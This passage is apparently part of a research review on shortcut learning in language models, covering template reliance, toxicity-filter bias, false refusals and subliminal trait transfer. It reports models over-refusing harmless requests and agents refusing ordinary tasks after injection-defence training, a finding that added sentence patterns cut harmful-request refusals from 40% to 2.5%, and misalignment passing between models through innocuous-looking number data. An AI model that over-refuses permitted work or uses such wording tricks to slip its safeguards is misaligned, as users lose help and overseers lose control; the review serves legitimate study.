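A more serious problem is that the training sentences never state which relation they are about. Shaib and colleagues left the relation out on purpose, because a phrase like "is located in" would have revealed that the subject was geography. But Catalonia has a country, a capital and a type of region, and a sentence about its "fundamental association" with something could refer to any of them. The models could identify the relation only from the template or the words that came with it.

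The cross-domain test then changed the template but still counted the old answer as correct. In one sample, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model had to complete "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". It answered "England", but the expected answer was "London" because the pair came from the capital relation. In another, the template came from the "instance of" relation, where the answers name the kind of thing something is. The model answered "province" for Catalonia, but the expected answer was "Spain". Both count as errors, but a person who had learned from the same examples might well have given the same answers. The models still got 40% to 51% right on exact wording, perhaps because some names have one obvious partner.

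The network that sorted stars and moons by position could have used shape instead, because the shape was still visible in the test pictures. The cross-domain sentences had no intended feature left to use. The experiment with these sentences therefore shows that fairly large language models can learn a link between a way of writing and a relation, and that the link survives a change of vocabulary. It doesn't show that the models would follow the pattern if the words clearly indicated something else.

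A better test would put two cues in conflict. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such an experiment, although its cue was the language of a text, not its grammar. The experimenters fine-tuned a language model to tell computer code from prose, using only Spanish code and English prose. When they tested it on English code and Spanish prose, it sorted them by language. Both features had predicted the label perfectly in training and both were present in the test, so the result shows which one the model had learned to use.

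*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) comes closer to testing grammar against meaning. The models had to judge whether a sentence takes some fact for granted, such as that Theo has a wife. In one set of examples, the researchers kept the sentence structure but swapped words so that the fact no longer followed. The correct answer was then "neutral", which the models gave only 24% to 52% of the time. Of the models tested, RoBERTa and DeBERTa stayed above 90% when the researchers changed the structure or the context instead. Unlike "Where is Paris undefined?", the examples in this task still have a correct answer after their meaning changes.

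However, models do not always favour form over meaning. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people readily learned to use an invented verb in new sentences without attaching any meaning to it. Language models did worse in passive sentences than in active ones, and the paper concludes that they depend more on meaning than people do when working out how to use a verb. It adds that the models' success may arise only because words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts.

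### Tests on finished models

Shaib and colleagues also tested models whose training they had not controlled: OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The prompts came from FlanV2, a collection of training data made by inserting examples into a fixed set of templates. In one task, based on Sentiment140, a model labels a short social-media post as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows accuracy on this task, again with the in-domain score first. It has no column for exact wording because the researchers used the answers to that wording to divide the prompts.

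| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

In a second task, E-SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For three of the models, the drops on synonyms were smaller than in Sentiment140: 0.15 for OLMo-2-7B, 0.31 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.23 for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick, which had no drop on synonyms in Sentiment140, had a drop of 0.03 in E-SNLI.

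OLMo-2-7B is the only one of the four models that Shaib and colleagues could confirm was trained on these datasets, so they call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and might be more likely to detect an odd question.

The OLMo-2-7B results on Sentiment140 also fit reliance on words better than reliance on templates, because the model did well on synonyms and badly on antonyms and disfluent prompts. GPT-4o's results on a summarising task come closest to the pattern predicted for reliance on templates. Its scores fell from 0.81 to 0.38 on synonyms, from 0.63 to 0.25 on antonyms and from 0.52 to 0.25 on disfluent prompts, but only from 0.70 to 0.62 on paraphrases.

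Some of these scores may be based on very few prompts. In the Sentiment140 table, all of Llama-4-Maverick's in-domain scores are multiples of one sixth, all of GPT-4o-mini's are multiples of one eighth, and both models' cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth. Groups of six, eight and nine prompts would produce these fractions, although larger groups could also produce them by chance. If the groups are that small, a single prompt would change a score by 11 to 17 percentage points.

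The scoring of antonyms is also awkward. If a post is labeled "positive" and the question is changed to "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", the correct answer is still "positive", so a model that read the question carefully would lose the point. In three sampled replies to such questions, GPT-4o-mini answered each time as if the "not" were absent. It may have missed the word or inferred that the usual label was wanted.

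Llama-4-Maverick's results on E-SNLI were almost the same in-domain and cross-domain. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, but a similar guess could explain it. The task is fairly clear from a prompt with two sentences and three familiar labels, even when the instruction is garbled, so a model could do about equally well with any template without having memorised the examples.

### How much of the drop selection could cause

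In the planted experiment, a prompt counted as "in-domain" if a name appeared with the template of its own relation. For the finished models, a prompt counted as in-domain if the model had answered that exact wording correctly. If GPT-4o labelled a post correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4 but incorrectly with 3 and 5, then templates 1, 2 and 4 were in-domain for that post and 3 and 5 were cross-domain. The researchers then compared the two groups on synonyms and the other versions.

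This selection can produce a drop by itself. Suppose that no template has any special link to a domain, and that some combinations of post and template are simply easier than others. Let *p* be the share of equally clear wordings of a prompt that the model answers correctly. The exact wording and its synonym are then two draws from the same prompt, so

P(synonym right | exact right) = E[*p*²] / E[*p*]

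P(synonym right | exact wrong) = (E[*p*] − E[*p*²]) / (1 − E[*p*])

where E means the average over all prompts. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, E[*p*] is 1/2 and E[*p*²] is 1/3. The model then scores 0.67 on synonyms of the prompts it got right and 0.33 on synonyms of the prompts it got wrong. The drop is 0.33, although grammar has played no part in it.

More generally, the drop from selection is the variance of *p* divided by E[*p*](1 − E[*p*]). It is 0 if all prompts are equally hard and 1 if the model always gets some prompts right and the others wrong. The measured drops on Sentiment140 synonyms were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.37 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. An even spread of difficulty would explain all of GPT-4o's drop and most of OLMo-2-7B's. Explaining GPT-4o-mini's drop would require more prompts with *p* near 0 or 1, or some chance variation in a small group.

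Shaib and colleagues also left out examples that a model got right with every template, because these had no cross-domain counterpart. Leaving them out would change the exact numbers, but the selection effect would remain as long as the other prompts varied in difficulty.

These results don't prove that the models ignored grammar. A template might be easy for a model because the model often saw it with that task or because it is clearly worded, and the test can't distinguish these explanations. Running the same procedure on a model that had never trained on these datasets would show how much of the drop comes from selection. For OLMo-2, researchers could instead classify the templates by how often they occur with each task in its public training data.

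Shaib and colleagues also found a possible safety problem. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests as originally worded. After they added text with a sentence pattern from another task, it refused only 2.5% in the most extreme condition. Zewe writes that such errors could make summaries of clinical notes less reliable, but the study did not test any.

### Planted patterns and three training methods

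Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted patterns in the answers instead of the questions. They wanted to know whether the method of fine-tuning affects how much harm such patterns do, and compared three:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives it a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and trains it to favour the better one.
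- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses answers marked individually as good or bad.

Shuieh and colleagues planted the pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. For example, the correct answers to questions about a document might contain a date while the incorrect ones did not. They trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on nine such training sets, producing 162 trained models in total. They then tested these on a wider range of prompts than the models had trained on. The table shows the average accuracy of the three model sizes at 10% and then at 90%.

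| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct answers contain a set word, such as "number" or "in" | 0.551 → 0.567 | 0.775 → 0.781 | 0.802 → 0.807 |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 0.538 → 0.643 | 0.787 → 0.779 | 0.800 → 0.751 |
| Documents: correct answers contain a set word | 0.466 → 0.469 | 0.305 → 0.307 | 0.311 → 0.306 |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 0.399 → 0.423 | 0.311 → 0.302 | 0.304 → 0.317 |
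| Documents: the answer is in the last 70% of the passage | 0.439 → 0.320 | 0.305 → 0.301 | 0.302 → 0.290 |
| Documents: the preferred answer is "no answer" | 0.465 → 0.108 | 0.309 → 0.284 | 0.307 → 0.200 |

The other three training sets concerned instructions with odd constraints, such as ending every sentence with a given word. In two of them, accuracy was close to zero for SFT and KTO and at most 0.133 for DPO, so it could not fall much.

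Most of the planted patterns did almost no measurable harm. Planting a set word in 90% of the examples never changed average accuracy by more than 0.016. But the models may have picked up useless habits that the test missed, since Shuieh and colleagues measured whether answers were correct. Almost any worked solution contains "in" anyway, and a model that adds a needless date to a correct answer can still be marked correct.

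The largest drop, from 0.465 to 0.108 with SFT, came from a set in which the preferred answer was always "no answer". A model that has mostly seen "no answer" as the right reply will give it too often. This problem is rather different from a sentence pattern or a ruler, because anyone who read a few of the examples would see the cause.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task, and that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in maths. The table supports the first claim better than the second. In maths, DPO and KTO were far ahead of SFT at 10%, and only SFT improved noticeably when the pattern became more common. On documents, SFT was ahead at 10% but had the largest drops.

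The settings may explain part of this. SFT made three passes over the data, while DPO and KTO made one, with learning rates at most a quarter of SFT's. On documents, DPO and KTO scored between 0.30 and 0.32 in all four sets at 10%, which suggests that they had changed the models little. A method that changes a model less will also teach it fewer unwanted patterns. SFT also trains only on correct answers, so a model can learn from it to write dates, but not that dates distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

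### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the five-version test on models released in 2026. The closest work, *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), found similar errors in models from late 2025, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model evidently had the right sum, but something about the question seems to have led it to contradict the user.

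These models' training data are not public, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose data include the FlanV2 examples that Shaib and colleagues used. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had asked for. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single set of coding problems.

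They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a data-extraction task from Tülu 3's training, with phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:". Although only the extraction task had asked for very short answers, Tülu 3's answers to the rewritten questions became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Results for Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, changed only slightly. This comparison makes it unlikely that the rewritten questions were simply harder. The tests on GPT-4o did not include a check of this kind.

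In another experiment, the researchers added LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, to maths problems without changing their content. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the answers used a Python program for algebra. When LaTeX was added to the problems, Tülu 3 wrote code for this program 50% more often, even though it had no access to it. It made up the results, which were often wrong, so its accuracy fell. Later training that rewarded correct maths answers did not remove this behaviour.

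Their strongest evidence comes from changing the training data. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples teach it to reject false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also rejected true claims in questions of the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new models, varying the number of these examples and the number of similar questions with true claims. The new models rejected fewer true claims when the training data had fewer of the original examples or more questions with true claims, and all of them still rejected over 90% of false claims. The original model made this error because its training data had too few questions of that form with true claims, even though each of the 250 examples correctly replied to a false one. The new models did not go through the reinforcement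 learning that normally follows, which Murray and colleagues found can either strengthen or weaken such habits.

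## Studies of toxicity filters and refusals

A toxicity filter scores how likely a comment is to be abusive, so that a website can hide it or send it to a moderator. Developers train filters on real comments labelled by people. Some words are much more common in abuse than in ordinary conversation, so a filter can learn to rely on those words. It will then flag harmless comments that contain them and miss abuse that doesn't. Language models trained to refuse dangerous requests can make similar mistakes.

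### Words for groups of people

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a neural-network toxicity filter on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced this to word frequencies. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

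These figures also give a rough estimate of how many comments containing the word were toxic. In the held-out test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, then

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58.

The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other words.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated share of comments with the word that were toxic |
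|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A filter that flagged every comment containing "gay" would therefore be right more often than not. As with the rulers, the problem was the proportions of the data, even if every label was correct. The network was able to use context, but the data contained too few harmless uses of the word to train it to do so.

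To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues put the names of groups into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything". This gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Only the template determined whether a sentence was toxic.

They then tried to remove the bias by adding to the training data 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. A control version got the same number of random passages instead. They trained each version ten times.

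| Training data | AUC, held-out comments | AUC, template sentences | Spread of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 |
| Plus random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 |
| Plus harmless uses of the words | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 |

AUC is the chance that a filter scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The last column adds up how far each group name's false-alarm rate was from the overall rate. Adding harmless uses of the words reduced this total by 29%, while adding random passages did not reduce it, so the word frequencies must have caused at least part of the bias.

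The held-out test was almost useless for detecting the bias, since the less biased filter scored 0.001 lower on it than the original. Dixon and colleagues found the imbalance in the data using a list of 51 words they had written by hand, which they named as a limitation of their method.

### Dialect and the people who label

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied a bias that a list of group names would not have caught. In one example, Perspective, a public toxicity filter, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%.

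The researchers examined two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The estimated probability of African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (*r* = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (*r* = 0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on African American English and on the English that the dialect model associated with white users.

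| Collection | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | Predicted "offensive" for a tweet with another label | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 24,783 tweets | Predicted "none" for a hateful or offensive tweet | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 99,996 tweets | Predicted "abusive" for a tweet with another label | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 99,996 tweets | Predicted "none" for a hateful, abusive or spam tweet | 4.2% | 30.5% |

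The tweets that the classifiers wrongly flagged were therefore mostly in African American English, and the ones they wrongly passed were mostly in white-aligned English.

Comparing accuracy by dialect would have been misleading. The first classifier was right on 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of white-aligned tweets. With so few errors in total, tweets without the "offensive" label could have made up at most about 12% of the African American English tweets in the test. The classifier could therefore do badly on those tweets and still have high accuracy for the dialect, but worst-group accuracy would have shown the problem.

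Sap and colleagues also ran the first classifier on 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey. On average, it gave tweets by African American authors a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors. The comparison uses self-reported race rather than inferred dialect, but it assumes that neither group's tweets are really more toxic on average, as the researchers state.

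Some of the bias may come from the labels. Sap and colleagues also had workers rate 1,351 tweets, and gave some of the workers a note about each tweet's dialect first. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers gave an average answer of 0.55 without the note and 0.44 with it, where "no" counts as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. About three quarters of the workers were white.

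If the original workers also misread the dialect, the error rates in the table are too low, because predictions that match a wrong label count as correct. A second reviewer who didn't know the dialect might have agreed with every label.

### Moderation tools in 2025 and 2026

Newer tools still make both errors. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial moderation services and estimated how much each word contributed to a decision. It found that the services relied too much on group names, so they flagged some counter-speech, in which people argue against hate, and missed some hateful messages that referred to a group indirectly. But implicit hate accounted for only about 20% of the misses.

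*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) examined AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch. The researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur. They concluded that AutoMod treats slurs as the sign of hate. The stronger evidence of a fault is that AutoMod missed the original messages, since adding a slur makes a message worse and a good filter should respond to it too.

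The right answer isn't always clear. Twitch's rules allow some otherwise banned words when people use them in an empowering way. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tests moderation models on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, using a policy that explicitly prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a group. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur arguably falls under both rules, so a model that flags it may have learned a shortcut or may have followed the policy as written.

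Many developers now use guard models, which are language models trained to screen the requests and replies of other models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares four of them with general-purpose models. All four had lower false-alarm rates than the general-purpose average of 32.9%, but two missed many of the harmful items (34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2% for ShieldGemma). Shortcuts don't explain all of ShieldGemma's misses, because its policy covers only four types of harm and the test included others.

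One of the benchmark's examples comes closer to showing a shortcut. The statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools contains no slur or swear word. The general-purpose model OLMo-2-7B did not flag it, while Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B did.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares guard models with a blocklist that rejects any text containing certain sexual words. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the blocklist was 0.25 for Llama Guard and about 0.50 for two other guards. This is weak evidence that the guards rely on specific words, because the blocklist and the guards are both meant to catch sexual content and would agree to some extent even if the guards understood context perfectly.

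Guard models can also learn a shortcut from the replies in their training data. According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), developers often build this data with models that have already had safety training. Replies that contain refusal phrases are then almost always labelled "unharmful", so a guard can learn to rely on the phrases instead of checking for harm. The researchers tested nine models from six guard families. They weakened the shortcut by changing some of the models' internal components, and the guards could still recognise real refusals.

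### Stock refusals

A false refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. For example, a version of Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, saying it could not help with "anything that could potentially cause harm or damage".

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, looked for the cause in the answers that developers use for safety training. These answers usually begin with a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explain what is wrong with the request. In the dataset they used, 1,922 of 2,163 answers had both parts in this order.

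They took 256 harmful requests from the dataset and had a larger language model rewrite the answers in several ways, leaving the requests unchanged. In some versions they moved the stock sentence, and in others they removed either that sentence or the rationale. They also varied how specific the rationale was, for example from a generic "this kind of behaviour is illegal" to a request-specific mention of counterfeiting. They combined each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and their answers, then fine-tuned base models on the result.

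The table shows how often the resulting versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests. Low scores are better for the harmful requests in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, while high scores are better for XSTest-Safe and OKTest, whose requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Another language model classified the replies to the harmless requests, counting partial or evasive answers as refusals, and its labels closely matched those of human raters.

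| Training answers | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest-Safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then rationale | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Rationale, then stock sentence | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Stock sentence only | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rationale only | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Generic rationale only | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Request-specific rationale only | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

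Removing the stock sentence raised compliance on XSTest-Safe from 0.39 to 0.71, and request-specific rationales raised it to 0.80. Safety fell only slightly. Without the stock sentence, compliance with harmful requests stayed at 0.02 on AdvBench and rose from 0.02 to 0.06 on MaliciousInstruct. With request-specific rationales, it was 0.04 on AdvBench and 0.05 on MaliciousInstruct. A model trained on rationales alone still declines in effect. When asked how to blow up a house, it replied that this was illegal and dangerous.

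The other models behaved similarly. Without the stock sentence, compliance on XSTest-Safe rose from 0.49 to 0.75 for Mistral-7B, from 0.44 to 0.68 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.37 to 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B. Models with 2 to 72 billion parameters also improved.

Every version contained the same requests, so any link between words like "kill" and harm was the same in each. Yet the models relied on such words to very different degrees.

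### Why the opening matters

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so if every refusal in training starts with the same few words, the first token in effect determines whether the model refuses. A single alarming word in the request may then be enough to trigger a refusal. This would explain why the stock sentence did less harm at the end of the answer than at the beginning.

Kim and Kim found some support for this when they measured the models' uncertainty about the first token as entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. On XSTest-Safe, entropy averaged 0.25 in the Llama model trained with the stock sentence and 0.84 in the one trained on rationales alone.

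They also blanked out the words of each request one at a time to see which ones affected the first token most. For 79 requests from XSTest-Safe, they judged by hand whether the most influential words carried the meaning of the request. These words carried the meaning in 78 cases for the model trained on rationales alone, but in only 7 for the model trained with the stock sentence. In 48 cases, the latter model depended mainly on a risky word.

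A fixed opening can lower compliance even when it isn't a refusal. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", the Llama model's compliance on XSTest-Safe was 0.44, not much better than with the stock refusal. The polite opening had less effect on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.54 with it, 0.37 with the stock refusal and 0.65 with neither. So a fixed opening seems to be a large part of the problem, but how large depends on the model.

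Varying the wording of the refusal does not reliably fix the problem. With 15 different wordings of the stock sentence, the Llama model's score rose to 0.55, but Gemma-2-9B's stayed at 0.44. Answer length doesn't explain the results. When Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each rationale, the Llama model scored 0.74, slightly higher than with the full rationale.

In their most direct test, they planted the shortcut by putting the stock sentence only in answers to requests that contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256 answers. They made a separate model for each of five words and tested every model on 50 harmless requests per word. The table shows the Llama models' compliance.

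| Word in the harmless request | No stock sentences in training | Stock sentence tied to this word | Stock sentence tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80–0.86 |
| kill | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80–0.86 |
| money | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| steal | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.64–0.70 |
| shoot | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.88–0.90 |

Some of these differences are small, since a single request changes the compliance rate by 0.02. The drop for "money" is also less specific to that word than it looks, because compliance fell to 0.42 even when the stock sentence was tied to another word. But the overall pattern is consistent and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with their three other models, which makes 20 combinations of model and word in total. In 18 of them, compliance was lowest when the stock sentence was tied to the word in the request, and in the other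 two it was joint lowest.

The main doubt is whether the results carry over to finished products, because companies use far more than 256 safety examples and also use reinforcement learning. But small datasets can have large effects, and some harmless-looking ones even lead models to produce toxic text. Kim and Kim's results also held when they increased the number of safety examples to 2,048. They got a similar result without training, by putting a few sample answers in the prompt. The base Llama model scored 0.52 on XSTest-Safe when the samples had stock sentences and 0.81 when they had only rationales.

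Wording can also affect refusals of harmful requests, as Shaib and colleagues found when they added sentence patterns from another task. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) report that refusal depended partly on a request's grammatical form, and that more varied training data reduced this dependence.

### Agents that refuse ordinary work

An unnecessary refusal can do more damage when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps with tools such as email or a file system. Because an agent may read a web page or document that contains hidden instructions from an attacker, developers train some models to ignore such instructions. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) measured how much this defence training worsens agents' performance on harmless tasks.

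Researchers gave agents 97 tasks, such as finding a report in a folder, and compared two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign. They also added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs, without any real attack. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Model | No defence training | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.6% | 80.4% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.5% | 14.4% | 1.0% |

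Defence training does not have to reduce task completion this much. Meta SecAlign, a version released by Meta, completed 85.6% of the tasks, although it uses the newer Llama-3.1-8B and so is not exactly comparable with the models in the table.

Li and Zhao attribute the losses to shortcut learning, but the added phrases can't explain all of them, because many agents failed at the first step, when they had read only their instructions and a harmless task. The SecAlign models refused to act at that point on 46% to 47% of tasks, perhaps because they had learned to avoid tools in general. The StruQ models rarely refused, but their first command was unusable on about 70% of tasks, which looks more like a lost skill than a shortcut. The Llama version usually recovered, since it completed 80.4% of the tasks.

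A separate test gives better evidence that the models relied on wording. Li and Zhao collected 61 harmless passages of technical documentation containing phrases that share words with real attacks, such as "override timeout settings". The Llama model trained with StruQ refused 70.5% of them, the one trained with SecAlign refused 24.6%, and the one without defence training refused none.

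## Experiments in which harmless-looking data change a model's behaviour

In the cases so far, models went wrong because of something in the input, such as a ruler, a sentence pattern or the word "kill". In the experiments below, researchers fine-tuned a model on data that looked harmless, and its answers to unrelated questions then changed. Usually the dataset as a whole caused the change, so there was no cue in the question that could be removed to correct the answer.

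### Owls in number sequences

In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait of a "teacher" model by training on data that the teacher generated and that have no meaningful relation to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

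In the main experiment, the researchers gave a model a prompt telling it to love owls and asked it to write sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They threw away every answer that did not match a strict format, so only numbers were left. They then fine-tuned the original model on these numbers, without the owl prompt, and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time after training on number sequences the teacher had generated. Students whose teacher had no favourite also trained on number sequences but named that animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone cannot explain the difference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked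 through maths problems.

A harmful trait can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that was misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, so it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining numbers still gave some harmful answers. One of these gave Hughes's news report its title, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. In another version, the researchers kept only maths solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment, but the student still became misaligned. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned. However, the transferred misalignment is fairly weak. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) describe it as diffuse and modest in size.

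Two findings suggest that the filter had not missed a hint. Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and asked language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably detected the trait. The stronger evidence is that a GPT-4.1 nano student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher picked up the teacher's preference, while a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from another developer, did not. A hint with an ordinary meaning should have affected both students. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because both started from the same checkpoint, or saved state of a model.

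The signal seems to be a difference between the numbers the teacher wrote and those the same model would have written without the owl prompt. According to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, earlier researchers had traced the signal to the few places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different digits. They found that the effect disappeared when they left those places out of training. A reviewer cannot tell which digits are unusual for a particular model without running that model.

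### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher model and a student model start from the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher can't move the student away from the teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026) give a short version of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose that training moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. The Jacobian *J* is a table that lists how much each output changes per small change in each parameter. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. Suppose the student tries to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One gradient step of size η then changes its parameters by

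δ = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ.

The inner product of δ and Δ is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction:

Δ · δ = η Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

This squared length is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student copies. This is true whatever those outputs are about, so number sequences can work as well as sentences about owls.

In an invented example, a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is *b*. The teacher is a copy of this model with *b* raised to 1. Then Δ = (0, 1), *J* = (1, 1) and *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = (1, 1), so training on the teacher's number outputs raises both of the student's parameters equally. At *a* = *b* = 0.5, the student's number output matches the teacher's, and its preference for owls is half the teacher's, even though its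 training data included no questions about animals.

The result is about parameters, though, and doesn't guarantee that the student gains the teacher's trait. If the liking for owls were *b* − 2*a*, the teacher would still have gained 1, but the student would have lost 0.5. This can't happen in the student's first step if the teacher acquired the trait by one small gradient step towards it, because Δ then points in the direction that increases the trait fastest.

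A student that starts from different weights than the teacher has a different Jacobian, and its initial error also includes every difference between the two original models. The product above is therefore not guaranteed to be positive, which is consistent with the finding that preferences did not transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5.

### After the first step

Real training takes thousands of steps, and Zhang and Chen point out that the proof guarantees the effect only for the first, because *J* changes as the student trains. Experiments with small networks suggest that the effect often persists beyond that step. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting point learned to recognise digits, although it trained on no pictures of digits and on none of the outputs that name them.

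*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) repeats this experiment and tracks the student during training. The student's accuracy at recognising digits averaged 55% and ranged from 26% to 76% across runs, while guessing would give about 10%. On 78% of steps, the adjustment that imitated the teacher also pointed towards better digit recognition. The average cosine between the imitation direction and the direction that improves digit recognition was only 0.0075, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The student therefore learned through a very slight bias sustained over many steps.

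Zhang and Chen also tried a harder case. They trained a network on both digits and pictures of clothes, then trained a teacher from it to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same network and copied only the teacher's digit outputs on digit pictures. In a network with four hidden units, the student confused trousers with sandals about 41% as often as the teacher. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, it hardly ever did. A shared starting point is therefore not enough to pass on the error, because the outputs that the student copies must also contain information about the relevant part of the teacher's change.

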